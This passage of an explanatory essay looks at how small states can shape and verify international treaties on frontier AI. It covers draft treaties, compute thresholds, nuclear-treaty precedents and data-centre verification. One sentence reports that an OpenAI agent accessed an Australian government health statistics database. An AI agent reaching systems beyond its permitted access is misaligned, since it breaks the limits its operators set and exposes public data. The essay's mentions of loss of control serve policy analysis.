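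They made three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

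The demands for shared incident reports and trusted evaluation are especially useful to small states. Iceland could not easily assemble a team to test every new frontier system, but it could use the results of a team it trusted. The proposed institution would also help with verification, which very few states of any size could do alone. However, the Call is cautiously worded. It speaks of "exploring" an institution, which commits nobody to building one, and it does not use the word "binding", although Garekar describes it as asking for "binding" international oversight.

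Twenty-two people from 20 states and the European Commission signed on the day of the launch, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Press counts vary, and Garekar gives more than 20 countries and the European Union. Ten of the 20 states have fewer than ten million people: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and Singapore. The United Arab Emirates has slightly more than ten million. Other leaders could still endorse the statement after the launch, so these numbers cover only the first day.

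Most of the ten are rich, and none is in the Caribbean or the Pacific. State A, the rich city-state, would have fitted in easily, but none of the ten closely resembles State C, the poor island with three digital officials. Three of the ten, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, were also on the Security Council when it met two days later, so the Call had supporters there. Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain signed too, so the two organisers had won the support of much larger countries for a text they had led.

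Neither leading power signed the Call, nor did Britain, France, India or Japan. Few countries signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed each in its first days, but none of the ten small states behind the Call was among the 37 countries that had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July. This may reflect existing diplomatic ties more than disagreement about AI safety, but either way, small states were not acting as a single group.

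### Singapore's idea for a framework convention

Five days after the Call appeared, Balakrishnan spoke for Singapore in the General Assembly's annual debate. He said the other members should "explore all options", including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Headlines fairly called this a proposal, though he did not offer a draft. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he told reporters afterwards that it was too early to conclude whether such a convention was necessary.

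A framework convention sets out general principles and creates institutions, and its parties add more detailed duties later, often in separate protocols. The UN's 1992 climate convention is the best-known example. This approach makes it easier for states to start before they agree on the difficult parts. It also lets them stop at the principles, since a state can accept those and stay out of a later protocol that would require it to give something up.

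Balakrishnan began his case for common rules with three dangers: people losing control of autonomous systems, criminals or terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and economic and political upheaval. He thought it was too late to halt development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He therefore argued that countries should keep investing in AI while building safeguards, including testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when a system goes wrong.

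He wanted the UN at the centre because it is the only top-level institution that every state belongs to. He argued that any lasting arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake, not only those with "the most advanced models" or "the deepest pockets". A new body might also be needed to set technical standards for AI, as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does for telecommunications, and to carry out verification, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear activities.

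He identified a lack of trust as the main obstacle and suggested beginning with scientific cooperation, which governments might accept even while they disagree about regulation. They could work towards a shared understanding of what AI systems can do, make their testing methods comparable, and set up quick ways to report serious incidents across borders. Several of these modest steps could go ahead without a convention.

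In the same speech Balakrishnan called for "a more flexible coalition" of states that would move first and let others join when they were ready. Such a coalition fits awkwardly with universal membership, but Singapore has some experience of building one. In 2005 Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed a small trade agreement. The United States later joined talks to expand it, which produced the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a much longer treaty that reflected many American demands. The small states that started the process could not stop the United States from withdrawing in 2017, but the remaining members kept most of the text in a new agreement, which Britain has since joined.

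Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework for AI in his UN speech. Formal treaty negotiations had still not begun two months after Singapore's speech, despite the Barbados summit's call for discussions. Researchers have written several draft treaties that negotiators could borrow from, but a government would first have to persuade others to negotiate.

### What did Washington and Beijing reply?

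At the Security Council briefing, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that talks between countries about AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The United States was willing to talk, and was already talking with China, but it objected to international bodies that might acquire authority over American companies.

If every state has one vote on frontier AI, nearly all the votes belong to governments that have no frontier developer and would lose little by restricting one. Some of those governments also depend on China. Even an American official who favoured strict safety testing at home could reasonably worry about rules made by such a vote. Small states can answer, with equally good reason, that AI systems can harm people in countries that had no part in making them. On the day of the briefing, Australia's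 prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database in his country.

The more an agreement relies on equal votes, the more formal power small states gain, but the less likely the United States is to join. A treaty might reduce this problem by using equal votes for general principles and requiring the leading powers' consent for inspections. Small states would then give up some of their equality to get an agreement that covers those powers.

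China took the opposite public position at the Council. It presents WAICO as a way to unite countries behind AI governance and meet the needs of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. This position is friendlier to small states, at least in tone. But supporting international governance does not mean consenting to inspection, and an organisation that China proposed, hosts and was the first to ratify is unlikely to begin by inspecting Chinese laboratories.

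WAICO could still affect UN decisions. Magliveras discusses the suggestion that China will use it for that purpose, and asks whether the UN could keep WAICO out of its deliberations if WAICO produced its own principles and guidelines. WAICO's small members might then influence a UN text twice, first through WAICO in Shanghai and again at the UN in New York. The text might also be largely settled before the other UN members saw it.

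### How do diplomats from small states gain influence?

Lupel and colleagues identify four methods small states use to gain influence: specialising in a subject, chairing negotiations, building coalitions and mediating. Chairing suits small states because others may find them less threatening and expect them to consult more widely. A chair can propose a compromise, decide when to take up a difficult clause, and sometimes write the draft that everyone else has to amend. This power is limited because a chair who openly favours one side will soon lose the negotiators' confidence.

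The UN's current AI forums came partly from this method. For the 2024 Summit of the Future, Namibia helped lead the negotiations on the main pact, Jamaica helped lead those on a declaration about future generations, and Sweden and Zambia led work on the Global Digital Compact. Lupel and colleagues count all four as small states, though Sweden and Zambia each have more than ten million people. The Compact called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly created both a year later.

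Coalitions let small states share work as well as combine votes. One delegation can follow the clauses on finance while another follows those on technology, and the group can propose a common text. A group led by Singapore, with more than sixty members, took part in shaping the 2024 pact. In climate talks, the Alliance of Small Island States pressed for years for a warming limit of 1.5°C, and the 2015 Paris Agreement commits its parties to pursue efforts towards it. This is one of the clearest cases of small states changing a treaty's wording, but the largest emitters have not changed course nearly enough to meet the goal.

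Specialisation usually requires money. Norway paid for Camelli and de Mooij's paper, which proposed a common framework for evaluating frontier models eight months before the Norwegian prime minister signed the Call. Whether or not the paper led to the signing, a rich small state can fund research and circulate ideas before anyone starts drafting. Singapore can also draw on its work in the network of government AI safety institutes. Mediation costs less but gives a state less control over the text. Switzerland hosted the first official US–China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but the United States and China decided what to discuss.

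The German political scientist Diana Panke has studied such methods in practice. Her *Dwarfs in International Negotiations* (2012) separates two kinds of strategy. Capacity-building strategies help a delegation make up for a lack of staff and information, for example by concentrating on a few priorities or getting help from a regional group. Shaping strategies aim to change the outcome through technical arguments, bargaining or coalitions. A delegation that lacks capacity will struggle to use shaping strategies well, because it cannot make a convincing technical argument about a draft it has not had time to read.

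Panke's *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013) examines similar questions in the UN General Assembly, using statistical comparisons and interviews with diplomats. States have equal voting rights there but do not participate equally, because those with larger budgets and staffs can be active on more subjects. Small states can partly offset this disadvantage by setting priorities and working through groups. Her research is good evidence about who takes part and who shapes a resolution, but it is less informative about frontier AI, where the companies and their home governments might not change what they do even if a resolution passes.

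### Too many meetings

The General Assembly does most of its detailed work in six main committees, which often meet at the same time, so a UN mission with three diplomats cannot cover them all. AI adds many more meetings, some in New York and others in Geneva, Shanghai or Strasbourg. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. Even if State C's three officials spent the whole year reading about these initiatives, they might still not know which ones mattered.

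A small state can miss important work on technical standards, for example. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which many AI products depend. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the effort to turn the standard into a testing system. The people who write such tests help decide which systems count as safe. A small state may have the right to join the discussion, but it needs an engineer who can follow it for months and an employer willing to release that engineer from other work.

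Companies now take part in the negotiations. In July the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. It cannot make rules, and the American and Chinese governments are absent. Camelli and de Mooij warn that smaller states may end up negotiating with firms as well as governments, and that the firms' technical advantages can give them political influence. For example, a minister who needs a company to build the country's tax system may hesitate to criticise it in public.

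Dependence on larger states has a similar effect. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), many countries face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that they can download and run. The Geneva meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and help countries develop shared safety baselines. Chatham House does not expect this to counter American and Chinese dominance, but thinks it could strengthen other countries' collective position. It might also reduce travel for small delegations if it replaced some existing meetings.

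### Would the leading powers follow the text?

In his September speech, Balakrishnan also defended the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a major treaty that small states did much to create. Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, helped start the process in 1967 with a speech about the ocean floor, and Singapore's Tommy Koh presided over the final negotiations, which ended in 1982.

The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, mainly because of objections to its rules on seabed mining. But the US navy relies on most of the convention's navigation rules, which the US government accepts as customary law. China ratified the convention but rejected a 2016 ruling under it that largely favoured the Philippines in their dispute over the South China Sea. Each power has tended to follow the rules that served its interests, whether or not it had ratified the convention,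 and small states had more success when their interests matched those of a major power.

Incident reporting may be the closest equivalent in AI. It appears in the Finnish-Norwegian Call and in Singapore's list of first steps, and the United States and China have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. Both powers have obvious reasons to want a warning when a dangerous system escapes, so the overlap does not prove that small states persuaded them. But it still makes it realistic for small states to ask that the warnings also go to the countries where the system might do damage.

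## What would the proposed treaties offer a small state, and is joining a free choice?

No formal negotiations on a frontier AI treaty are under way, so the detailed plans come from researchers, most of whom wrote mainly with the United States and China in mind. A small state would want to know who would make decisions under these plans, what it would owe and receive, how members would treat it if it stayed out, and whether it could leave after joining.

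Most of the plans limit AI by limiting computation. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a treaty can set a total above which training needs permission or is illegal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and explained that this measure is appealing because more computation tends to produce a more capable system and governments can count the chips used. But algorithms improve, so developers need less computation each year to build an equally capable system. Somebody therefore has to keep changing the limit, and a small state should care as much about who changes it as about the limit itself.

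### Two treaties written out in full

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles intended to halt progress towards AI that is much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and think that building such a system too soon could plausibly cause human extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter text with a similar aim.

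| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A coalition led by the US and China that tries to bring in every state | Open to all states; takes effect after two ratifications |
| Who decides | An Executive Council, at first only the US and China, by consensus | A yearly conference of parties with no stated voting rule, and later an agency |
| Main duties | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²²; large chip clusters kept in declared sites | No systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation above 10²¹; reports on large stocks of chips |
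| Benefits | Access to AI chips, under monitoring | A promise to cooperate on sharing benefits |
| States outside | Presumed refusal of chips; possible attack if they pursue superintelligence | No penalty |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters | Six months' notice |

Miotti's treaty is easy to join and to leave. As with the Council of Europe's convention, very small states could bring it into force on their own, without restraining anyone who trains frontier systems. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so a small state could not count on a court. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Every party would also have to prepare and regularly test a plan for halting a dangerous training run, even a country with no data centre where one could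 happen.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrain the leading powers much more, but it would also give them control of the treaty. Through an Executive Council, they would set policy, appoint the head of the technical body that runs inspections, and amend the text without anyone else's consent. The reason given is that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve each change. Other parties could suggest amendments, raise complaints and attend a review conference every three years, and the Council could invite some of them to join its debates, but none of these rights includes a vote. State C, the poor island with three digital officials, would at least pay no dues, because the Council's members would fund the regular budget.

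Any party could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within twelve hours to stop it. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so this more generous rule has never been tested in practice.

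The duties would apply to training runs well below the frontier. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The proposal estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach that total in roughly a week. A university in State A, the rich city-state, might therefore need both countries' approval for a fairly ordinary research project.

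### Certification, audits, a narrow core and a time limit

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries, instead of companies, whose oversight of civilian AI meets shared standards. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and ban exports of specialised chips to those countries. Both bans could be conditions of certification, in which case State C would have to police its imports to stay certified.

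In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say the organisation could begin with "just a few major players", who would set the first standards. They hope it would also give a voice to affected communities around the world. How much of a voice would depend on which precedent the founders copied. They mention both the International Civil Aviation Organization, where each member state has a vote in the assembly, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The task force has about forty members but assesses some two hundred jurisdictions. Barbados, which isn't a member in its own right, spent four years on the task force's list of countries under increased monitoring.

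Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This could appeal to a small state, because the network might be able to stop an American or Chinese company. But in early 2025 the paper listed such institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Singapore is the only small state on that list with an institute of its own. If seats in the network went to countries with institutes, most small states would have none. Scholefield and colleagues also acknowledge that current tests can't certify that a system is safe, so the network's members would need to use a good deal of judgment.

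*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), published by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes the lightest obligations. Its binding rules would cover only loss of control over frontier systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Cooperation on testing methods and incident reports would be voluntary, and governments would keep full discretion over everything else. The binding rules would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. This compute threshold is a hundred to a thousand times the limit in the other two drafts, so few small states would have anything to declare.

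Stauffacher ties these rules to promises of access, arguing that most nations will reject any regime in which the countries with the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He wants states to negotiate this bargain in the UN's Global Dialogue, and he wants the UN's Scientific Panel to review the threshold. This would suit small states well, but the Dialogue does not currently negotiate anything. His model is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banks to national rules. That model is less inclusive than the Dialogue, because the Basel Committee, which wrote many of those standards, has members from only 28 jurisdictions.

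*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out a five-year agreement to limit training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need a chance to respond if an outsider started catching up.

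Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign first and then press other states to follow. About half of NATO's 32 members have fewer than ten million people. Estonia is one of them and would help write the agreement, while State C would be among the countries pressed to accept it.

### An invented example: why a state might join and still lose

Suppose that access to AI is worth 8 to a small state when there is no treaty. If the state joins a treaty, it keeps that access but loses 4 by carrying out duties such as inspecting data centres and giving up some research. If it stays out, members restrict its access, which is then worth only 2. The treaty also lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, and that reduction is worth *r* to every state, whether or not it joins.

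| | No treaty | Treaty, and the state joins | Treaty, and the state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Duties | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Lower global risk | 0 | *r* | *r* |
| Total | 8 | 4 + *r* | 2 + *r* |

Once the treaty exists, the state should join, because 4 + *r* is more than 2 + *r* for any *r*. But it is better off than it was without a treaty only if 4 + *r* is more than 8, so *r* must be above 4. If *r* is 1, the state joins and ends up with 5, a loss of 3. If *r* is 6, it ends up with 10, a gain of 2. A government would sign in both cases, so its signature is evidence that joining was better than staying out, but not that the treaty made the state better off.

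Governments will disagree sharply about *r*. Scher and colleagues point out that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. A government that believes this should accept almost any duty that would substantially reduce the danger. A government that considers the danger remote will put *r* near zero and see the same treaty as imposing duties in return for something it already had. *r* also depends on the treaty's design. Stauffacher's narrow core would place very little burden on a small state, but it might not reduce the risk by much either if dangerous systems can emerge below 10²⁶ FLOP.

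The penalty for staying out can be defended as a way to prevent free-riding. Under a treaty without one, such as Miotti's, an outsider would keep its access and also benefit from the lower risk. It would have 8 + *r*, against 4 + *r* for a member, so every state would prefer to let others carry the duties. If they all did, the treaty would fail and each would be back at 8. When *r* is 6, states that join under threat of a penalty each finish with 10 instead. This defence works best for states whose absence would matter. State B, which hosts large data centres, could undermine the treaty by staying out, but State C has hardly any chips, so punishing it would protect almost nobody.

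The penalty also determines how much the founders can demand. If they raised the burden of duties from 4 to 5, the state would still join, since 3 + *r* is more than 2 + *r*. In this example they could keep raising it until it reached 6. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they could do this after the state had joined, because the Executive Council can amend the treaty alone and a state that leaves must remove or destroy its large chip clusters.

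Real states would have different numbers. Under that same draft, outsiders could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member countries, although the draft mentions that members could cut this off too. State C, which would rent anyway, might therefore lose little by staying out, while State B could lose an industry. A large country without a frontier company, such as Brazil, faces the same gains and losses as a small one, but it has more bargaining power because foreign developers want its customers.

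### Is consent under pressure still consent?

Joining is usually a free choice in law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. At the conference that drafted the convention in 1968 and 1969, a group of developing countries wanted the same rule to cover economic and political pressure. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A state that joined an AI treaty to keep its supply of chips would therefore be legally bound by it.

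Whether State A's choice was free in any fuller sense depends on what it was entitled to before. Nobody owes it advanced chips, and the United States already refuses to sell them to some buyers. A supplier that attaches conditions to a sale is bargaining, and the buyer can look elsewhere. The proposed coalition would change this by uniting rival suppliers. A small state that dislikes American terms can currently download a Chinese model. If Washington and Beijing agreed on common terms, it would lose that alternative and much of its bargaining power.

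Scher and colleagues would also let any party take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, on credible evidence that a state was developing superintelligence or was about to, whether or not that state had joined. Under their draft, any unauthorised training above the limits would be presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, so a non-party that hosted one large training run could become a target.

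The paper presents this as a last resort. It rules out annexation and regime change, requires a public explanation, and argues that explicit rules make abuse less likely than implicit ones. It bases the right to act on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That is a weak basis, because Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The parties could promise not to retaliate against one another's strikes, but that promise would not bind a target outside the treaty. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, so the United States and China would be judging strikes that either of them might have carried out.

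### Should a few powers run the treaty?

The practical case for rule by a few powers is that an agreement between the United States and China could stop most of the risky work, while an agreement among the other 191 UN members could stop very little of it. Two governments can also act faster than 193. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If a large assembly took three years to lower a threshold, developers could by then build a system as capable as the one the threshold was meant to prevent, using one twenty-seventh of the computation. If the two powers reduced the risk of catastrophe, people in Tuvalu would also be safer, even though their government had no vote.

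The main reason to give Tuvalu's government a say is that its people would also suffer if the United States and China mishandled frontier AI. Protecting them is a good reason for the two powers to restrain themselves, but it does not explain why those powers should also decide which AI models a university in Singapore may train.

A council of two might also favor its own companies. Scher and colleagues would apply the same training limits to the United States and China as to everyone else, which is a real concession. But the limits apply only to new training, so companies could keep using the systems they already had. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. A newcomer could not lawfully train the equivalent, so the treaty would preserve the lead of the companies that were ahead when it began. Scher and colleagues could reply that developers have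 released many of these models openly, and that anyone could go on using them. Even so, the Council would have to agree unanimously before any country could buy equipment for making AI chips, and it would control the exceptions to the training limits. Its two members could use these powers to protect their companies from competition without admitting it.

Critics of rule from above also expect governments to follow imposed rules less faithfully. An AI treaty would depend on officials in many countries to search for hidden chips and protect whistleblowers, and a resentful government might do only the minimum. The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence on whether governments behave this way.

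### The two classes of state in the nuclear treaty

In 1958 Ireland began pressing for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously backed its proposal. The United States and the Soviet Union then took over the drafting, and in 1967 they submitted identical texts that became the basis of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

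The NPT divides states into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties must never acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspections of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so the other parties cannot change these terms on their own.

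The treaty supports the case for rule by a few. Two rivals produced it, and nearly every country has joined. Scher and colleagues note that most observers credit it with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most small states probably gained from it. Few of them could have built a bomb, so they gave up little by joining, and each was safer if its larger neighbours had none. In the terms of the joining example, *r* was high and the duties were light.

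The great majority of states without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty have complied with it, however unfair they considered it. But most of them did not want nuclear weapons. Nearly every government wants AI, so complying with a strict AI treaty would mean giving up more, and resentment might matter more. Resentment has already had some effect in the nuclear case. When inspectors sought wider powers in the 1990s, Brazil and Egypt declined to grant them, partly because they thought the nuclear-weapon states had not kept their own commitments under the treaty.

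The five powers' conduct gives more support to the critics. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This gave the other parties unusual leverage, since the powers badly wanted the treaty to continue. At the 1995 conference in New York, some non-aligned countries favoured renewable 25-year terms so that they could keep demanding progress on disarmament. The United States lobbied hard for an indefinite extension, and Canada gathered more than a hundred sponsors for it. Because a majority was certain, the conference adopted the indefinite extension without a vote.

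In exchange, the other parties obtained a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. States adopted a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The Middle East zone does not exist. The United States and Russia made large cuts to their arsenals, mostly through treaties between themselves, but Finke notes that the last of these, New START, has expired. Other states grew impatient with the pace and negotiated a complete ban on nuclear weapons in 2017, but none of its 95 signatories has nuclear weapons.

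In 1995, the parties without nuclear weapons gave up a recurring legal right in exchange for promises they could not enforce, but it is less clear that they should have refused. If the treaty had lapsed, small states would have lost its protection along with everyone else, which is presumably why many governments supported the indefinite extension.

### What could small states ask for?

Small states have some leverage before they sign. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to extend to every country, because developers could move to any country outside the halt. The founders would therefore need signatures from small states, especially those that, like State B, have the power supply and data centres to host a forbidden project. A group of such states could ask for better terms in return for signing.

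Rotating seats on the governing council are the most visible request. Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear inspections. The agency's wider membership elects most of that board's 35 members for two-year terms. A council of two bears little resemblance to it. Simply adding a seat to the proposed Council would not work, because the Council decides by consensus and a single small state could then block any decision. The founders would probably offer a seat without a veto, whose holder could hear the arguments and report back to other small states. State C could not easily spare anyone for this, so a Caribbean or Pacific group might do better to share a seat and a team.

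A double majority rule would protect members even in years when they had no seat. A decision would pass only if two groups both approved it, for example the states with frontier developers and a majority of all the parties. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has such a rule for tightening its limits when consensus fails. Approval then requires two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. In practice the parties have settled these decisions by consensus, though each group negotiates knowing it could block the result.

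For AI, a double majority would let the leading powers keep their veto but stop them from raising other states' duties on their own. In the joining example, it would stop the founders from raising the burden of membership from 4 towards 6 once states were inside. It would also slow decisions, so it would need an exception for emergencies. Scher and colleagues propose that the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The same exception could work here, with a double majority giving the approval instead of the Council.

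A sunset clause, which ends a treaty on a fixed date unless its parties renew it, would give members a regular chance to renegotiate. It is most useful to the states that the treaty has harmed. In the example, a member with *r* below 4 would be better off if the treaty ended, so it can credibly threaten to vote against renewal. A member with *r* above 4 would lose by carrying out the same threat, and the leading powers might realise this. Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to expire could prepare for a burst of development once it did. Access might not return to normal if suppliers had reorganised their business around the treaty.

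Finke's five-year term would have the parties reconsider the treaty much sooner than the NPT's 25-year term did. But Finke also suggests that, if unanimous agreement seems unlikely, the treaty could name a subset of signatories whose consent would be enough to move to the next phase. If that subset were the United States, China and a few allies, a small state could voice its views at renewal, but its consent would not be needed. To give small states a say in the outcome, the clause would have to specify that all parties vote on renewal, perhaps by a double majority.

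To use any of these votes well, a government needs to know how the treaty is working. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, while other parties might receive a summary of test results. There is reason for caution, since inspection data could reveal military secrets or show a competitor how to build a better system, and every extra recipient adds a risk of leaks. But small states would not need model code or the layout of a data centre. They could ask for a guaranteed right to inspection findings, notices of serious incidents, the reasons for each change to a threshold, and a record of every inspection request the Council refused.

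The leading powers would give up less by granting such a right than by sharing control, so small states have a fair chance of getting it. Small states would do well to seek a double majority on new duties as well, and to be willing to concede a rotating seat. State C's officials could read a two-page list of refused inspections in an afternoon. If most of the refusals concerned sites in one country, they would know to ask about them at the next conference.

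## Can a small state find out whether the leading powers comply?

Verification means gathering evidence of compliance and judging it. To learn whether the United States and China were keeping to a frontier AI treaty, a small state would need evidence from data centres it has no right to enter, run by companies that guard their work closely. It could use a list of refused inspections to decide where to look, but it still wouldn't know what those inspections would have found.

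No state can yet fully check whether the leading powers comply. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules about what data centres compute if an agreement began today, though they probably could after about five years of serious effort. Even the United States would struggle to prove what a Chinese data centre was training. A small state has far fewer means of its own, so it will mostly depend on what others decide to tell it.

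### What is there to check?

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists three things a verifier would want to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty.) Which of the three matters most depends on the rule. To check a cap on the number of chips a country may own, a verifier only needs to find and count them. To check a limit on the size of training runs, it needs to know how the chips are used. A ban on releasing models with dangerous abilities requires somebody to test the models.

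*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verifying compliance with rules on how developers use their chips into four checks. The verifier must confirm that the work a country has declared took place as described, that this work obeyed the rules, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared data centres.

Doing well on three of these checks cannot make up for failing the fourth. Suppose a treaty body would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 40 per cent at undeclared ones. A government planning a violation would prefer an undeclared site, so the detection rate that matters is close to 40 per cent. A small state that received favourable reports about declared sites could easily overestimate how well the treaty was working.

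### Declarations and inspections

Verification usually starts with declarations, in which owners report how many chips they have, where they keep them and what they use them for. This requires a law that obliges companies to report, a registry, and officials who can spot gaps, but no new technology. However, a declaration alone establishes only what the owner is willing to claim. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which studies several earlier treaties, attributes the Biological Weapons Convention's failure to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme to the treaty's lack of verification and reliance on self-reporting. Defectors eventually exposed the programme.

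Sales and production records are one way to check declarations, because very few companies make the most advanced chips and their parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Singapore, where one of the memory makers has factories, is among the few small states in this supply chain.

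Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Inspectors also need to know where the chips are, but Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres gives a location for only about 15 per cent of them.

At that address, inspectors would count the chips, compare the number with the declaration, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). They need trained people and the host government's permission, but little special equipment. Inspectors could not establish what the chips are doing, since the same hardware can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer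 customers' questions.

### Monitoring inside the data centre

A verifier needs instruments in or beside the chips to learn what they compute. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds. Security features inside a chip can keep traces of the programs it runs. Network taps record a sample of the data passing between chips. Sensors measure physical signs such as power use, which the verifier can compare with the amount of work the owner has declared. The verifier can also rerun random segments of a declared training run on its own computers to see whether the results match.

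Companies and armies will not let foreigners read all this information, so Harack and colleagues propose a way to check it without revealing it. While the data centre runs, its equipment produces "cryptographic commitments", short strings that can later confirm that a piece of data is unchanged, without disclosing it. The owner later takes the data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together. Checking the data against the strings shows that it is the original. Test programs then check whether the data complies with the treaty's rules, and only the results leave the building, so the owner's model and the details of the tests stay secret.

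Some of this technology exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected one another's code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without the owners having to reveal the data. Harack thinks the underlying method, confidential computing, is probably good enough for commercial models. He does not think it can be trusted with state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a great power.

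Other verification tools are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but offers only a schematic design. Precise monitoring might also require a sensor or tap for every chip, which Baker and colleagues say would mean making and installing millions of devices. These tools cannot monitor data centres that lack them, a limit that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges in its own proposal.

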